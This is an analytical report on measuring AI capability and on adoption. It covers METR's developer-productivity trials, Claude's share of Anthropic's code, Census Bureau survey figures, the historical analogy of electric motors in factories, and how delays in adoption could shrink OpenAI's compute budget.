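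The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a fix after comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The study also didn't include any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. According to OpenAI, the tests that come with a human fix sometimes check for that particular solution and fail others that work.

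A test can also understate progress once most models score highly on it. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, 2 to 10 points ahead of the other models in Anthropic's comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, its score was almost twice the next best. A forecaster who followed only the computer-use test would have overestimated how much finished work the older models could deliver and then missed most of the improvement.

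### METR's trials with experienced developers

Developers adopted AI tools earlier than most other workers, and for a time the tools slowed some of them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

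Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had forecast a cut of nearly 40%.

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said AI made the work less tiring, which may be why it felt faster. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code, or later models.

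METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals around both estimates included zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

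The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers for reasons unrelated to AI.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The estimates differ because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

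Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among its developers. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Share of code and share of work

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Other measures from the company suggest a much smaller effect on its overall work.

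| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | over 90% | September 2026 |
| Code contributed per engineer, compared with 2024 | over 45 times | July–September 2026 |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output with AI | about 4 times | March 2026 |
| AI research and development work led by Claude | 26% | August 2026 |
| Speed of AI research, compared with no AI help | less than 2 times | August 2026 |

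The last figure is Anthropic's own judgement, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's later investigation gave a similar result, implying a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

Writing code makes up 25 to 35% of software development, according to Dubach (2026), and the rest is work such as planning, review and testing. If coding takes 30% of a developer's time and Claude does nine-tenths of it instantly, the developer works only 1.37 times as fast, assuming the other work takes as long as before.

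AI use can also change how much code developers write. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work, although they took longer to finish. Anthropic itself said that an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

The share also depends on what counts as code. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May, and over 90% when scripts and experiments are included. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market filing doesn't define what counts as a contribution or disclose how much of Claude's code people had to correct.

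Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users still typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude started from a person's general instruction even in the 26% of research and development that it led.

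### What a test leaves out

A test usually supplies all the information the model needs to solve the task. At work, much of that information is in people's heads or in old conversations. Developers in METR's first trial said that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking piece of code had to stay.

Reliability matters more in a long job, because a single mistake can spoil it. If each step succeeds independently:

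**chance of a flawless job = (chance of getting each step right)^(number of steps)**

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% the chance is 90%. Agents can find and repair some of their own mistakes, so they usually do better than this. On the Remote Labor Index, though, agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes but failed at short jobs such as writing down music from a recording. Time horizons, which METR measures mostly on programming tasks, are therefore a poor guide to freelance work in general.

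Someone also has to check the result. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, but the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Judges had to open the model in design software to see this, and the AI judge couldn't do that reliably. Human judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare each project with the professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have.

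Real requests are often vague, so part of the job is working out what the client wants. AI agents are improving quickly at this too. On the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether it succeeded, so these rates may be too high, but generous grading alone would not explain such a large rise.

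### When checking cancels the gain

Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if it is wrong. The average time is:

**time with AI = instructing + checking + (1 − success rate) × time by hand**

The table uses a task that takes two hours by hand and ten minutes to explain to the agent.

| Success rate | Time to check | Average time with AI | Compared with 120 minutes by hand |
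|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 minutes | 102 minutes | 15% less |
| 40% | 38 minutes | 120 minutes | no gain |
| 40% | 60 minutes | 142 minutes | 18% more |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 94 minutes | 22% less |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 70% less |

With a 40% success rate, AI saves no time once checking takes 38 minutes. The third row happens to be close to the slowdown in METR's first trial, but checking can't have been the only cause of that slowdown. Developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work, or a little over ten minutes of a two-hour task. They also spent time writing instructions and waiting.

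Skipping the check can be worse than not using AI. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time and each unnoticed mistake causes 40 hours of work later, mistakes add an average of two hours per task. Including the ten minutes of instruction, the average task takes 130 minutes. A developer might accept that risk in a prototype, where a mistake does little harm, but not in a payment system.

The same reasoning applies to a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails:

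**saving = success rate × freelancer's price − cost of running the AI − cost of checking**

At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the expected value of an attempt was $32 for a project at the median price and $100 for one at the average price. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, so a run that used the whole budget would have lost money in both cases. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the expected value rises to $83 and $261. If Fable 5.2 costs as much to run as Fable 5, trying it first now makes sense for many larger projects but often not for small ones. These figures assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

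### How long adoption took in software

The lag in software depends on what counts as the first demonstration. In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about a third of the bug fixes in METR's SWE-bench sample. In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which could edit and run code by itself. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Its main improvement in METR's study was that maintainers objected less often to its code quality.

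Two dates help show when coding agents came into regular use. Respondents to METR's survey had used coding agents for seven months on average, so a typical respondent started around August 2025. At Anthropic, Claude was writing over 80% of merged code by May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code.

| Starting point | Months to August 2025 (typical start in METR's survey) | Months to May 2026 (80% of merged code at Anthropic) |
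|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024, first substantial test scores | 14 | 23 |
| February 2025, preview of Claude Code | 6 | 15 |
| September 2025, better code quality | already in use | 8 |

Early adopters began routine use about a year and a half (14 to 23 months) after the first demonstration. Much of that time passed while the models improved. Once the models wrote code that maintainers were more willing to accept, Anthropic took at most eight months to hand most of its coding over to them.

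Most software companies were slower to adopt coding agents. In February 2026, a year after its preview, Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. But agents were spreading quickly, and Anthropic reported in June that the share of GitHub projects with signs of their use had more than doubled since late 2025. In surveys collected by Dubach, at least 90% of developers already used some AI coding tool, but that includes people who only accept an occasional suggestion. Across the industry, two years is closer to a minimum for the lag between the first demonstration of agents and their routine use.

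### Why other work may take longer

If freelance work followed the same pattern, the 41.3% score of November 2026 would lead to routine use by early adopters between January and October 2028. Routine use could come sooner, because the Remote Labor Index already requires work that a client would accept, while the programming tests of 2024 did not. If it came eight months after that stage, as it did at Anthropic, it would begin in July 2027.

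Software has advantages that most other work lacks. A developer can undo a bad change and run automatic tests in seconds, which nobody can do for an advertisement or a floor plan. The people who build coding agents also use them all day and fix the problems they run into. Freelancers spend part of their time finding out what the client wants, which the index doesn't measure.

Even people who write code as part of another job adopted agents more slowly. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, about a year after Claude Code appeared. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

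Outside software, too, there may be no single date when AI becomes good enough. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI performed about 6,000 text-based tasks. They found steady improvement across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If the same is true of whole jobs, people will hand over the easily checked parts years before the rest, and the measured lag will depend on which part a forecaster counts.

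## Business adoption of AI compared with electrification

Even the early adopters of coding agents took about a year and a half to make them routine, and the rest of the economy is moving more slowly. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American firms with employees used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

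### Official figures and their wording

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how its question about AI has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and bookkeeping. Since 19 October 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI, and has explained that this used to be called AI.

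The 2025 change in wording nearly doubled the reported rate of AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. That implies a rate of about 9.6% under the old wording, two months before the new wording gave 17.3%. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose 2.6-fold, probably because factories that used AI only in the office could now answer yes.

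After the 2026 change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, AI use rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers.

The wording stayed the same between those two changes, and use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than 11 months. This rise supersedes the late 2025 finding in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* that business adoption was stagnating.

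Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. Around the start of 2026, 18% used AI and 22% expected to within six months, according to a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). By the end of June, 21.7% used it. More recently, firms have underestimated their adoption. In surveys up to early May, between 20 and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 25% were using it by November.

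Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that about 20% of European Union firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms used it in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Among German firms with at least 250 employees, 73% used AI, compared with about 41% of American firms of that size. This gap doesn't show that German firms are ahead, because European statisticians ask about specific technologies, such as text analysis and speech recognition, and a manager who wouldn't describe dictation software as AI might still report using it.

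### Why surveys and payment records disagree

| What researchers measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI | October 2026 | 57% |
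| US workforce at firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |

More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a lower figure for AI use than one that weights firms by number of employees. The Census Bureau's figure was 18% in late 2025, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives gave 78%. Allen considers weighting the main reason for this gap, but when the Census Bureau weighted its own results by employment, its figure rose only to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 points.

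Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys ask and who answers them. The Atlanta survey listed seven technologies, including robots and autonomous vehicles, and only 54% of the workforce was at firms that used language models. Allen also suggests that firms may think the Census Bureau is asking only about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report some use.

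The worker survey suggests that the Census Bureau misses some AI use. If 41% of workers use AI in their jobs, at least 41% work in places where somebody uses it, yet the Bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32%. Part of the difference could come from self-employed and government workers, whom the business survey leaves out, and part from employees who use chatbots without telling their managers.

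Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who tend to use more digital tools than other firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the records also miss free chatbots and AI features in other software. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) adds that a payment doesn't prove that anyone used the product.

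The trend within one survey is more useful to a forecaster than the level reported in any survey. These percentages don't measure how much work AI does, since a firm where one person uses AI to draft an email counts the same as a firm that has automated its customer service.

### Which work firms give to AI

Most business spending on AI is for software development. In October 2026, engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending whose purpose Ramp could identify, according to Inc. Russia. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Firms often use cheaper models for support, so this growth brings AI developers less revenue than the same amount of coding would.

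Outside software, people mostly use AI to help with work they still do themselves. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos. Among workers who used AI, 64% used it mainly to draft, summarise and brainstorm, 26% used it for recurring tasks, and 6% used it to automate a process with little human involvement. Nearly all of those whose jobs included writing messages used AI to write them. People therefore first hand over tasks that a single worker can delegate and check without changing how anyone else works.

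Small-business owners report a similar pattern. In a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These graduates are probably more interested in new tools than most owners. Even so, the share of AI users who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

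### The electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David explained why a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large gain in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

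A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Engineers put machines close to the shafts and built factories several stories high. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work unchanged.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders no longer needed heavy ceilings to hold the shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But a factory owner with a good steam plant had little reason to scrap it, and few architects or engineers knew how to design the new kind of building. David calculated that the spread of motors for individual machines accounted for about half of the acceleration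 in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

AI was used for roughly the same share of work in early 2026 as electric motors were in 1899. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. AI reached this level about three years after the launch of ChatGPT, while electric motors took 17 years. The comparison is rough, partly because executives are not typical workers.

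### Shorter lags and hidden investment

Electricity spread slowly partly because it was an old technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that 15 technologies reached 166 countries an average of 45 years after invention. The lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before computers.

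Comin and Hobijn measured the time until a country first began using a technology. For AI that lag is already close to zero in most countries, where anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. A short lag before first use is therefore weak evidence that intensive use will follow quickly.

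Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a further delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general technology such as computing, firms must retrain staff and redesign their work. Statisticians record the cost of this effort but mostly don't count the result as an investment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its processes. Its measured output per employee falls by about 5%, although the five are building something valuable. When the new process later raises output, measured productivity surges because the investment behind it was never counted. After correcting for uncounted investment of this kind related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

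AI's early results fit this pattern. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But firms would also report no effect if AI were not very useful to them. The J-curve predicts a later surge only if firms are investing in reorganisation now, and there is limited sign of that outside the technology industry. In the small-business survey reported by MHL News, only about one in ten workers had been offered formal AI training.

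### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that its largest economic effects will take decades. They distinguish three stages: advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the reorganisation that lets society benefit. Faster progress in methods doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

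Safety is one of the main reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow adoption. Hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it in practice, it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after failures like this, people in high-risk fields will demand strong evidence, and regulators will require it. Developers also need to see a system in real use to find out where it fails, but they can't let it make many mistakes on patients or on public roads. Self-driving cars took years to expand for this reason.

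Their other main reason is that people and organisations change slowly, however good the technology is. The German survey gives some support for this. Among firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 65% said they lacked the knowledge, 61% had concerns about data protection and 60% were unsure of the legal consequences. Only 36% thought AI cost too much. However, most German firms without AI had not considered it, and the survey gives no reasons for those firms.

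Critics reply that AI doesn't need anything like a new factory, because the expensive equipment is in data centres that someone else owns and an office worker can use it through an existing computer. This removes much, but not all, of the delay that David described. In the same German group, 47% of firms said AI was incompatible with their existing equipment or software. A company may also have to reorganise its records before an agent can use them, and decide who is responsible when the agent makes a mistake.

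The speed of personal adoption is better evidence against a delay of decades. More than a billion people use AI four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals, including doctors, already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. In the Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, 19% of small-business workers said that employees had driven adoption by trying tools on their own, and 11% said that management had driven it.

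Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use AI only occasionally. Allen reports that in late 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% reported using it daily or on every day of the previous week. Both figures had grown by nearly a third in a year. At that rate, daily use would reach about 36% after four more years, which is slower than enthusiasts expect but much faster than the adoption of the electric motor.

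New firms could shorten the delay further, since they have no old processes to replace. During electrification, fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway were among the first to give each machine its own motor. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. In the Census data, firms with one to four employees use it slightly more than those with five to nine. New firms can take over quickly in markets such as advertising or software, where customers switch easily, but a new hospital or bank would still need licences, premises and the trust of its customers.

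The reply that matters most for forecasts of AI ability is that developers can use AI in their own research without waiting for outside customers or regulators to agree, and they already know how to use the tools. Anthropic's 1.7-fold speed-up, implied by METR's findings, came from this kind of internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about adoption in hospitals and banks even if AI ability advances much faster than they expect. But developers still need chips for their research, and internal use doesn't bring in the money to buy them.

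### How adoption pays for chips

The largest technology companies were expected in late 2025 to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. According to Mint, JPMorgan Chase estimated that annual AI revenue would have to reach about $650 billion to justify this spending, compared with about $50 billion at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have annualised revenue of about $115 billion. Revenue would have to grow by a little over 50% a year from that level to reach $650 billion by the end of 2030.

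That growth depends more on how heavily firms use AI than on how many use it. According to Inc. Russia, about 1% of the firms in Ramp's sample provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the sample. The median firm in the top 1% by spending pays $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. If employers paid $16.32 a month for each of the roughly 160 million American workers, they would spend about $31 billion a year. The rise from 17% to 25% of firms is therefore a poor guide to revenue on its own.

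AI use can also grow much faster than revenue because prices are falling. In October the average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 21%, while spending rose by 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, customers used about 29% more tokens that month. Developers had to serve the extra tokens for almost no extra revenue, which they can do only if their own costs fall as quickly.

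OpenAI's plans illustrate the possible effect of a delay in adoption. The company forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, and its July budget leaves about $806 billion for compute from 2027 to 2030, after $50 billion this year. The table compares reaching $350 billion in revenue in 2030 with reaching it in 2032, assuming that revenue grows steadily from $50 billion in 2026 and that compute spending grows by a constant percentage each year.

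| Year | Planned compute spending | Revenue on plan | Revenue with a two-year delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $82 billion | $81 billion | $69 billion | $12 billion |
| 2028 | $135 billion | $132 billion | $96 billion | $37 billion |
| 2029 | $223 billion | $215 billion | $132 billion | $83 billion |
| 2030 | $366 billion | $350 billion | $183 billion | $167 billion |

The delay costs OpenAI about $300 billion over the four years. If investors provide no more money than they would have anyway, and OpenAI takes the whole loss out of its compute budget, then:

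**affordable compute spending = planned spending − revenue lost**

In 2030 that leaves $199 billion instead of $366 billion. OpenAI's spending in 2025 and 2026 is roughly $13.5 billion a year per gigawatt in use. At that price, OpenAI could afford an average of about 15 GW during 2030 instead of 27 GW, which would put its compute about 15 months behind plan. If the same share went to pretraining, the largest run for a 2031 model would fall from about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP to 0.9 × 10^29.

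As with the financing strain of 2026, the effect would fall mainly on hardware for 2028 and later. If investors still believed in the 2032 revenue, they could reduce the effect by lending OpenAI the missing $300 billion, and the hardware would arrive on time. They might instead take slow sales as a sign that the revenue would never come, and increase the effect by withdrawing funding included in the example. Cheaper chips would also reduce the effect, since $199 billion would then buy more than 15 GW.

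Even the full reduction in hardware would have a limited effect on what the 2031 model could do. It would shrink the training run by a factor of about 1.8, which algorithmic progress at its usual rate would offset in about seven months.
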